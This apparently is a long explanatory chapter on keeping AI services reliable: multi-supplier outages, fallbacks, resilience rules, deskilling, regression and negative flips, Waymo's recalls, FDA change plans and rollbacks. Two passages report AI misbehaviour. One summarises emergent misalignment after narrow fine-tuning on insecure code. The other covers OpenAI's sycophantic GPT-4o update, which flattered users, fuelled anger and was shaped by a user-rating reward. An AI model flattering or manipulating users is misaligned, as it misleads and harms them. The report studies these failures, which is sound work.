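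Counts of user complaints exaggerate how much more common outages became between 2025 and 2026. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of problem reports. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and had drawn almost no reports in early 2025. A service that gains many users will pass ten times its old median more easily, even if it breaks down no more often.

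The easiest fallback is another model from the same supplier, which covers some outages. Anthropic's status page listed incidents on ten of the 15 days to 26 August, many of them confined to particular models. On 17 August, for instance, Claude Opus 5 was working again while Claude Sonnet 5 was still degraded. But on 16 August, a fault that began with logins degraded the website, the API and the coding tools together, so a customer with two Claude models would have had problems with both.

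The value of a second copy depends on the kind of fault. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents in language-model services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. A spare data centre protects against infrastructure failures, but not against a wrong configuration that the supplier has copied to every site.

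### When several suppliers fail at once

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half. Grok went down at 6:30 a.m. Pacific time for three and a half hours. Its owner, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Claude's errors began at about the same time and ended at 9:16 a.m. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI said a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 until it applied a fix at 8:17, and it recorded more errors later that morning.

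Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, so it is plausible that the Grok and Claude outages shared a cause, but neither company has confirmed one. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that the three largest cloud companies had reported no downtime. It also mentions a theory that users locked out of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which does not fit that theory very well.

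Whatever the cause, the outages overlapped for far longer than expected if the two services failed independently. ChatGPT was unavailable 0.36% of the time and Claude's website 0.6%, so if their failures were independent, both would be down together for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or about three minutes in 90 days. On the morning of 3 September alone, their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes. This comparison is rough, because many requests still got through that morning and a single event cannot establish a rate, but it is enough to show that a buyer should not estimate joint downtime by simply multiplying the two percentages.

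Some overlapping outages have a confirmed shared cause. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare traced the fault to an automatically generated file that had grown too large for its software. The two models ran on different computers, but users reached both through Cloudflare.

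An intermediary that offers several models does not guarantee protection either. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several suppliers, also had problems on 3 September and blamed them on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google's Gemini kept running with only minor faults, so customers who had chosen it as their backup fared better. Businesses whose software calls OpenAI's API may also have fared better, because the incident OpenAI logged covered ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Notebookcheck observes that outsiders can hardly tell which suppliers share infrastructure, and recommends running a small model on the customer's own hardware. Such a model gives weaker answers, but it shares almost nothing with the cloud services that could make both fail at once.

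Even suppliers that share no equipment have limited spare capacity. For example, two suppliers might each serve 100 requests a second and be able to handle 130. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other receives 200 requests a second and has to turn away 70, or 35% of them, including some from its original customers. With four such suppliers, the failure of one would raise the load on each of the others to about 133, just over the limit. Switching works well for the first firm to do it but gets worse as more firms follow, just as remote staff can help one car at a dark traffic signal more easily than many at once.

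### Why the second model behaves differently

A firm that reaches its second supplier still has to work with a different model. A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among them. Those probabilities depend on the model's training data and on later tuning that shapes its style, its caution and how it follows instructions. Suppliers differ in all of these, so the same prompt produces different answers. Engineers also refine a prompt by trial and error on one model, so its wording ends up correcting that model's tendencies. For example, an instruction to be brief that works well on a wordy model may make a terse one leave out the policy number.

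Differences between models that are hard to notice when comparing single replies by eye can add up when software depends on the answers. If an automated process has ten steps that each need a reply in an exact format, and the first model gets the format right 99.5% of the time, the whole process succeeds 95% of the time (0.995¹⁰). With a replacement that gets the format right 98% of the time, it succeeds only 82% of the time.

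Confidence thresholds do not transfer between models either. Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example accepts a claim without a clerk's review when the model's confidence is at least 90%. If the first model is right on 95% of such claims and the backup on 88%, switching to the backup raises the number of errors per thousand of these claims from 50 to 120. The company can avoid this by testing the backup on claims whose correct categories are known and setting a separate threshold for it. It has to do this before an outage, and again whenever either supplier changes its model.

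A firm can keep a backup ready by sending it a small share of the ordinary work, perhaps 5%, all year round. This reveals expired passwords and broken formats while the main supplier is still working, though the answers on that share will be somewhat worse. For many tasks the firm does not need to switch. Insurance claims can usually wait three hours for the supplier to recover, and a late answer does less damage than a wrong one. Hospital triage cannot wait, so it needs a tested alternative, which in most cases means people.

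### Whether the rules cover this

Financial regulation already deals with the loss of a supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage the risks of their IT, test its resilience and report incidents. British regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance (the maximum tolerable disruption) for each important business service, and to show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios.

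Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that there is a gap between these resilience rules and the rules on trustworthy AI. Trustworthy-AI texts such as the AI Act and the NIST framework deal with whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented, while resilience rules deal with whether a service carries on when the system fails. A bank could fully satisfy the trustworthy-AI rules and still depend on one outside model, with no rehearsed way to manage without it. The resilience rules, in turn, miss silent degradation, because supervisors wrote them with outages in mind and silent degradation would never breach a tolerance expressed in hours.

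Shelby proposes extending the rules firms already follow. A firm would list every AI component that an important service relies on and classify each by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it. A component is "substitutable" if another model could replace it, "degradable" if the service could fall back on clerks or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if there is no alternative. The firm would set a limit for wrong answers as well as for downtime. It would also test its fallbacks by using them and add up everything that depends on a single supplier.

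The texts discussed earlier support the first half of the argument fairly well, though Shelby overstates the distinction. The NIST framework and Article 15 of the AI Act address continuity only loosely, and they focus more on the AI system than on the service around it. A provider could comply with Article 15 and still leave its customers not knowing how to cope with a morning like that of 3 September.

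The claimed blind spot in the resilience rules is less certain. The British rules require a tolerance to include a length of time but also allow other relevant measures, which could include a limit on wrong decisions. DORA's definition of an incident covers damage to the integrity of data as well as its availability. Supervisors could therefore treat a badly drifting model as a disruption without any new law. Shelby says that AI systems are already within the scope of both regimes, so the gap is mostly in practice. To show that gap, he offers three invented examples and an argument about company departments that rarely share a register, but no survey of what firms do.

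His classification also has a weakness, which became clear in September. A firm may rate a model as substitutable because it could switch suppliers within an hour. That is true on an ordinary day, but not when thousands of other firms with the same plan try to switch at once. Shelby acknowledges that no single firm can see this shared dependence and leaves it to regulators, who in Britain can bring critical suppliers under direct supervision. Until they do, a firm would be wise to rate a model as substitutable only if the alternative has reserved capacity or runs on the firm's own machines.

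The most useful part of the framework is its rule that a fallback that exists on paper but lacks resources is "not a control". Waymo's hotline was a fallback of this kind on 20 December. A bank could have the same problem if its chatbot settled 900 of 1,000 enquiries an hour and its staff could handle only 120. On a normal day, staff would have time to spare because only 100 enquiries an hour would reach them. If the chatbot failed, 880 enquiries an hour would go unanswered, and the backlog would reach about 3,500 after four hours. Shelby warns that the real danger is the temptation to cut staff below the level the fallback needs, and every month without an outage makes the cut look safer.

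### Whether people keep the skill to take over

Having enough people is not much help if they have forgotten how to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and afterwards used it on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it, all done without the software. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

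This resembles a fallback, because the doctors had grown used to help and then worked without it. But the study cannot show that the software caused the decline, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study doesn't show how trainees would fare. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

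A larger study of office work points the other way. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites their finding that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The agents seem to have kept some of this gain. When the assistant broke down and gave no suggestions, those who had used it still worked faster than before it was introduced.

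The two results are compatible. The support agents read suggestions written in the style of their best colleagues and could learn from them, while the doctors' software marked a spot on the screen, which may have spared them the search. If this explains the difference, people lose skill mainly where the machine takes over the activity that keeps them in practice, but two studies of such different jobs are too little evidence to confirm this.

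Keeping a person alongside a working system does not guarantee a good fallback either. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Inaccurate advice made them less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A clerk who is there to catch the model's silent errors is probably exposed to the same effect if they see the model's category before reading the claim.

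Liu and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do some tasks unaided, that learners form their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and that teams practise for periods when the AI is unavailable or gives poor answers. They concede that direct evidence on such training for AI is still at an early stage. For the insurance company, unaided work would also give the model's error monitor timely labels, from claims that clerks sort without seeing the model's answer.

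## Maintaining a learned system without breaking it

Labels from unaided work would let the insurance company notice sooner that its model has got worse. The company then has to repair the model, and the repair can cause errors on claims the model used to sort correctly.

When ordinary software charges the wrong late fee, a programmer can find and correct the line that calculates it, and code that never uses the fee runs exactly as before. A learned model has no such line because its behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, most of which play some part in most answers.

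### How a change spreads

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and other Google engineers called the problem entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". Their warning covered inputs, training settings and thresholds as well as weights.

When engineers remove one input from a model and retrain it, the weights on the remaining inputs can change. Suppose a model predicts the cost of a claim as x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.8. The source of x₂ breaks, so the engineers remove that input and retrain. Since x₁ partly predicts x₂, the weight on x₁ rises from 1 to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. For a claim with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the prediction rises from 1 to 3.6, although x₁ was never faulty.

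Sculley and colleagues also warned about patches stacked on top of a model. If a model overestimates repair costs by €200 and another team subtracts €200 from its output, the result is right. If someone later corrects the model itself but the subtraction remains, the final estimate becomes €200 too low.

In a neural network, a training step on input x changes the weights by ηg∇f(x), where f is the model's output, η the step size and g the size and direction of the correction. The output for a different input x′ then changes by approximately

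Δf(x′) ≈ ηg ∇f(x′)·∇f(x)

The dot product is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. A repair needs this overlap to be useful, because the company wants a correction on one burst-pipe claim to carry over to the next. But the overlap can also change the answers on flood claims, where the old answer was right.

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes, gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class. The researchers chose questions that brought out the behaviour, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often it would occur in everyday use.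 An engineer who tested only the model's coding would have missed it.

### The repair cycle

Engineers start a repair by reproducing the failure, which requires the same model version, input, settings and surrounding data. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so engineers also have to measure how often the failure occurs. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it won't appear in 20 runs, so 20 clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked.

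The team next collects similar cases with known right answers, along with cases that look similar but should keep their old answer, such as flood claims when the fault concerns burst pipes. Before training, it sets aside some of both kinds for testing, because a model can do well on its training examples without learning anything general.

The quickest remedy is often a patch outside the model, such as adding a rule that sends every burst-pipe claim to a clerk, changing a threshold or rewriting a prompt. Rules are predictable and easy to remove, but they pile up and begin to interact. Retraining can correct the underlying fault, though it takes longer and changes more. Researchers have also tried editing single facts directly in a language model's weights. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that as edits accumulated,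 models first lost earlier edits slowly and then broke down abruptly.

Before release, the team runs a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on cases that the old one handled. It can then run the new version in shadow mode, where the software records its answers on live inputs without acting on them. The team then releases the new version in stages, giving it perhaps 5% of the work, then 25%, then all of it, and pausing at each stage to let problems appear.

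The pauses between rollout stages have to be longer than the delay in getting correct labels. If the company's labels arrive after 30 days, a release that goes from 5% to 100% in two weeks finishes before the first label arrives. Such a rollout catches crashes and slow replies but misses wrong categories. Drift detectors and hand-checked samples can give earlier hints of those errors.

Shadow mode works only if acting on the new version's answers would not have changed the inputs that followed. It suits sorting claims, because how one claim is sorted hardly affects the next. In driving, steering into another lane changes the road conditions the car has to respond to afterwards, so a shadow version that would have changed lanes is never tested on those conditions.

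The last step is to confirm that the original failure no longer occurs in normal use, which means waiting until the conditions that caused it recur. Teams are tempted to skip this step because the service is already running and the repair ticket looks finished.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Over N cases with right answers y, the negative flip rate is

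NFR = (number of cases where old = y and new ≠ y) / N

Suppose the insurance company tests a retrained model on 10,000 old claims, and errors fall from 600 to 500.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,200 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 300 |

On 10,000 cases, the new version fixes 300 errors and adds 200, so its negative flip rate is 2%. The net gain of 100 correct answers raises accuracy from 94% to 95%. The same rise could have come from 100 fixes and no new errors, or from 600 fixes and 500 new errors. If the two versions made their errors independently, there would be about 470 negative flips (0.94 × 0.05 × 10,000).

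The overall improvement is real. If the update made no difference on average, the 500 claims that changed would split between fixes and new errors like coin tosses, with an expected 250 fixes and a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count of 300 fixes is more than four standard deviations higher.

But the new errors may be mostly in one group. Suppose 500 of the claims are for burst pipes, the old version got 30 of them wrong, and the update fixes 10 of these errors but adds 120. The error rate for burst pipes rises from 6% to 28% while the overall rate falls. A team should therefore check which cases flip as well as how many, and block the release if the flips are in cases where an error does serious harm.

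Negative flips also hurt people who have learned to work around a model's faults. Suppose clerks knew the old version's weak spots and caught exactly the 300 errors that the update fixed. Before the update, 300 other errors got past them. Afterwards 500 do, because the clerks are still checking the claims that the old version got wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019) found in experiments that an update that made the AI more accurate could make the person and the AI less accurate together.

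A flip can occur only where the two versions give different answers, so measuring flips requires labels only for those cases. In the example, the versions differ on 500 claims, plus any of the 300 claims that both got wrong where they chose different categories. In shadow mode, experts could check only those 500 to 800 claims.

### Training methods that limit the damage

One way to reduce flips is to train the new model to imitate the old one, particularly where the old one was right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) did this in *Positive-Congruent Training* with a loss of the form

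L = Σ [ error on case i + (α + β·cᵢ) · distance between new and old outputs on case i ]

where cᵢ is 1 if the old model got case i right and 0 otherwise. A large β makes it costly to depart from the old model's correct answers. They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by replacing a small network with a larger one. Ordinary training produced negative flips on roughly 4% of the images, and their method cut this to roughly 3%, but the new model lost more than a point of the accuracy that it would otherwise have gained. For a photo-sorting app this is probably a bad trade. It may be a good one for a hospital whose staff have learned where the old model can be trusted.

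Some flips come from randomness in training. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points disagree on some cases, and averaging the outputs of several networks cancels out part of this disagreement. Averaging reduces flips without lowering accuracy, but running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. Later work has trained a single network to imitate the average, which avoids most of the extra computation when the system is in use.

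Catastrophic forgetting is a more severe problem, in which training on new material destroys an ability the model already had. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number, then learned to add two, and lost much of its ability to add one. If a company trains its model only on the new burst-pipe claims, the model may lose much of its ability to handle every other type of claim.

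Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) proposed protecting the weights that matter most to the old task. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. For a single weight whose old value is 0 and whose best value for the new task is 1, with a new-task loss of ½(w − 1)², the total loss, including the penalty, is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λF). The weight moves to 0.91 if λF is 0.1, but only to 0.09 if λF is 10. On a series of ten Atari games, the method let one network learn several games in turn that it forgot under ordinary training, though it did not perform as well as ten separate networks.

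Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, is simpler and often works better. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues updated a language model with 10 billion weights on new text. With only 5% old text in the mix and a suitable schedule of step sizes, the updated model did about as well as one trained from scratch on all the text. A larger change, from English to German, needed more replay. Replay requires the old data, which the team may not have if privacy rules required its deletion or another company trained the model.

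A team can also change fewer weights. A common technique called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in tests on programming and mathematics, LoRA preserved more of the model's other abilities than full retraining did but taught it less of the new material. Every method here gives up some learning, computing time or storage in return for stability, and none eliminates flips, so the regression test remains necessary.

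### When the supplier changes the model

A firm that rents a model cannot use these training methods on the supplier's updates because it has neither the weights nor the data. It may not know that the model has changed.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version followed the instruction to reason step by step less often. The share of programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version had begun to put extra formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70% of its answers ran.

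So the model had arguably become better at programming, but a customer whose software ran the answers directly would have seen four fifths of its working cases fail. The supplier's own tests may miss this kind of flip, because a person reading the answer would see nothing wrong.

Suppliers reduce the problem by offering dated versions that customers can keep using while newer ones come out, which postpones the change until the supplier retires the old version. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. If a firm has 40 automated tasks and an engineer needs three working days to retest and adjust each one, two engineers would need twelve weeks, but the minimum notice is less than nine weeks.

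People who use a model through a website have had less protection. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Software customers kept access through the API, so the sudden change affected the people least able to test for it. Many users complained that the new model was colder or disrupted the way they worked, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

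A customer can keep a few hundred of its own tasks with known answers and run them every day. A sudden rise in disagreement with the previous day's answers shows that something has changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced a change. When the supplier gives notice that it will retire a model, the customer can use the same tasks as a regression test for the replacement.

### Three repairs to Waymo's freeway driving

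Waymo owns its cars and writes their software, so it can make all the repairs that a customer of a hosted model cannot. It still failed to keep its robotaxis out of freeway construction zones in 2026, after three attempts.

| Repair | What Waymo changed | Next known entries into closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 April | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures | Seven cars on 18 May |
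| June | New driving software, more remote assistance, better handling of planned closures | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November | Narrower operating scope, to keep cars away from closures | Three cars on 9 November |

Waymo described the first failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted on 17 June. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

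The difference between the two sets of failures matters for testing. A better list of planned closures helps a car that is about to take a closed ramp more than it helps a car already on the freeway that steers between cones to avoid something else. The April repair may therefore have fixed the fault it addressed without fixing the May fault.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the NHTSA report, as amended on 2 July, the company began updating the cars on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one.

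Waymo brought public passengers back to freeways later and in stages, starting with Phoenix on 29 July and with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the company used simulation and testing during the break and promised to watch the return closely. As reported, this was close to the full repair cycle.

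The incursions started again in the autumn. Citing the second recall's documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight closed-lane incidents by 6 November and three more on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) adds that Waymo had narrowed the cars' operating scope three days before the last three incidents. In those three, the cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

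California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. He said the latest incidents came after the corrective actions that followed 18 May. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a second recall. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and the company was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

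### What verification could have shown

Replaying the 13 entries of April and May in simulation would have shown whether the June software avoided those closures, but not how it would handle a different layout of cones. To test that, Waymo would need many variations, with missing cones, glare, wet roads or a braking lorry in the next lane, including some that its engineers had not used while developing the repair. The company may have done all this, but it has not published its results.

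A trial on public roads would have been a weak test. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every four and a half days. If a tenth of the fleet had driven on freeways for a week with software that failed at this rate, the expected number of entries would have been 0.15, with an 86% chance of seeing none. The trial would have had to last about 139 days to have a 95% chance of at least one entry. Staged closures on a test track give evidence much faster because every run includes a closure. A fault that appears in one closure out of 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent runs.

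Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat each entry as independent. Of the 24 entries in April, May and the autumn, at least 15 happened on three days. The cars run the same software, so if one enters a closure, the next probably will too. A simple safeguard would be an alert, triggered when the first car enters a closure, that reroutes the rest of the fleet. This might have prevented up to 12 of those 15 entries, depending on how far apart they were in place and time.

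The number of entries into construction zones doesn't show whether the June repair failed altogether, because the cars may have passed more closures after it. Thirteen cars entered construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and there were 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. By then the fleet had grown, and Waymo had added freeway service in Austin in September, as CBS News reported. If the cars passed five times as many closures in the autumn, their failure rate per closure fell by more than 80%, but if they passed the same number, it fell by only about 15%. To calculate the rate, Waymo and its regulators need the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, which neither recall's public account includes.

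A later update may also have undone part of the repair. Waymo's cars routinely receive the latest software release, so the version on the road in October was probably not the one the company tested in June. The second recall also covers the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the first covered only the fifth. The June test is weak evidence about the later release or the sixth-generation system, unless Waymo repeated it on every release and checked for negative flips, meaning construction zones that the previous release handled correctly and the new one did not.

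It is also unclear whether Waymo's school-bus recall fixed the problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December, the company described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. All affected cars had already received new software. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened an inquiry into whether that software worked, because most of the reported violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

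In both cases, the recall looked complete once every car had the new software. Measured that way, the freeway repair took 42 days, from 18 May to 29 June. The definition of MTTR used earlier includes verification and ends when correct service resumes, so by that measure the repair was still unfinished in November. The DMV's conditions are closer to the second measure. According to CBS News, it will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

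### Approving changes in advance

If every repair to a medical AI device needs a new approval, the manufacturer may leave a model alone even when its performance is declining. In Europe, an update to such a device can count as a significant change and trigger a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, a paper on European law, explains that manufacturers therefore often sell a model that stays fixed.

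The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other change falls under the usual rules and may need a new submission. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued that August and replaced a December 2024 version.

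*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, lists three parts of a manufacturer's plan for changing a model. The description of modifications states what the manufacturer may change, for example by retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test the change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The impact assessment weighs the change's benefits and risks.

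The most valuable part of a plan is setting the pass marks in advance. A team that has spent months on a repair has a strong incentive to choose a test that the repair will pass, and a plan removes that choice.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, retrained its model under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients classified correctly). The protocol confined each patient's data to one of the training, tuning and test sets, and it required the new version to do no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

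Subgroup comparisons would catch a concentration of errors like the one on burst pipes if the plan had named that subgroup, but they do not limit negative flips within a group. The update in the earlier example, which fixed 300 cases and broke 200, would pass any test that required only that the average not get worse. A manufacturer could add a maximum rate of negative flips to its protocol, which would be sensible for a device that doctors use every day.

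Few devices have a plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 with one among the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The count does not show how many manufacturers have used their permission to update in this way.

The main criticism is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform* paper argues that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them. The criticism is strongest for unexpected adverse events. A manufacturer can easily anticipate a new scanner and write a retraining procedure for it, but few would have listed a pandemic that changed both the patients and the diagnosis. SAGES views plans more favourably, as a way to make improvements quickly without weakening oversight. Both views can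 be right, since routine drift is far more common than a pandemic, and a plan that handles routine drift leaves reviewers more time for other changes. The European Union's proposed reform would introduce similar plans for medical devices, and its AI Act already allows them.

More guidance may follow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which sets no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is asking whether manufacturers should monitor the underlying foundation model (a general-purpose model, often another company's) as well as their own. A change control plan binds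 the manufacturer that wrote it, but if the device runs on a rented model, the supplier can change or retire that model on its own schedule. The manufacturer may then have to repair the device because of a change it didn't make.

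## Restoring a model or service to a known good state

A team can often go back to the last version that worked, even if it has not found the cause of a fault. This is usually faster than the full repair cycle, but the team must know which version was good and have kept everything that version needs.

### Recovery objectives

Operators set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest that a service may take to come back after a failure. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the most data that the service may lose, expressed as time. With an RPO of 15 minutes, the service may lose at most the data recorded in the 15 minutes before the failure.

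The RPO determines how often to make copies. Suppose the insurance company starts a copy of its claims database every hour, and each copy takes ten minutes to finish. If the database fails just before a copy is complete, the company has to use the previous one, which is 70 minutes out of date. To meet an RPO of one hour, it has to start a copy every 50 minutes.

Both targets assume that someone knows when the failure happened. The company took a week to notice its model's bad sorting, and every copy of the database from the eight bad days contains wrong categories. Going back to the last clean copy would also delete eight days of new claims and payments, so the company has to keep the records and sort the affected claims again, about 800 of them at 100 a day. It can find them easily if it stored the model's version number with each decision. (If the model is an agent that acts on other systems,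 its actions there need reversing separately.)

Restoring the model itself takes more than its weights.

| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The old model is gone, and retraining rarely reproduces it exactly |
| Training data and code | The team cannot retrain without a faulty batch of data |
| Reference data that the model looks up | The old model answers from new or damaged documents |
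| Prompts | The same weights behave differently |
| Configuration, such as routing, thresholds and reasoning settings | Requests reach the wrong servers, or the model spends less effort on them |
| Serving software, including the compiler | The software picks the wrong words from correct probabilities |
| Hardware settings, such as chip type and number precision | Rounding differs, and some answers change |

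The versions must also be compatible with each other, so it is safest to store and test them as one set. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of failures involving most rows of this table.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

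OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of a model rollback. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Detection therefore took about three days and repair about two.

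OpenAI rolled back the update before it had diagnosed the problem. On 2 May it still had only an early assessment, that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together tipped the model towards sycophancy. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The great advantage of a rollback is that it can be done before the cause is known, but users also lost the good parts of the update, including work on memory and fresher data.

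The update had done well in tests before release, partly because none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users had also tried it and seemed to like it. OpenAI judged the model in that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of feedback had helped cause the fault, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a release.

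### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse in the summer of 2025. The faults were in the systems that ran the models, so going back to older weights would not have helped.

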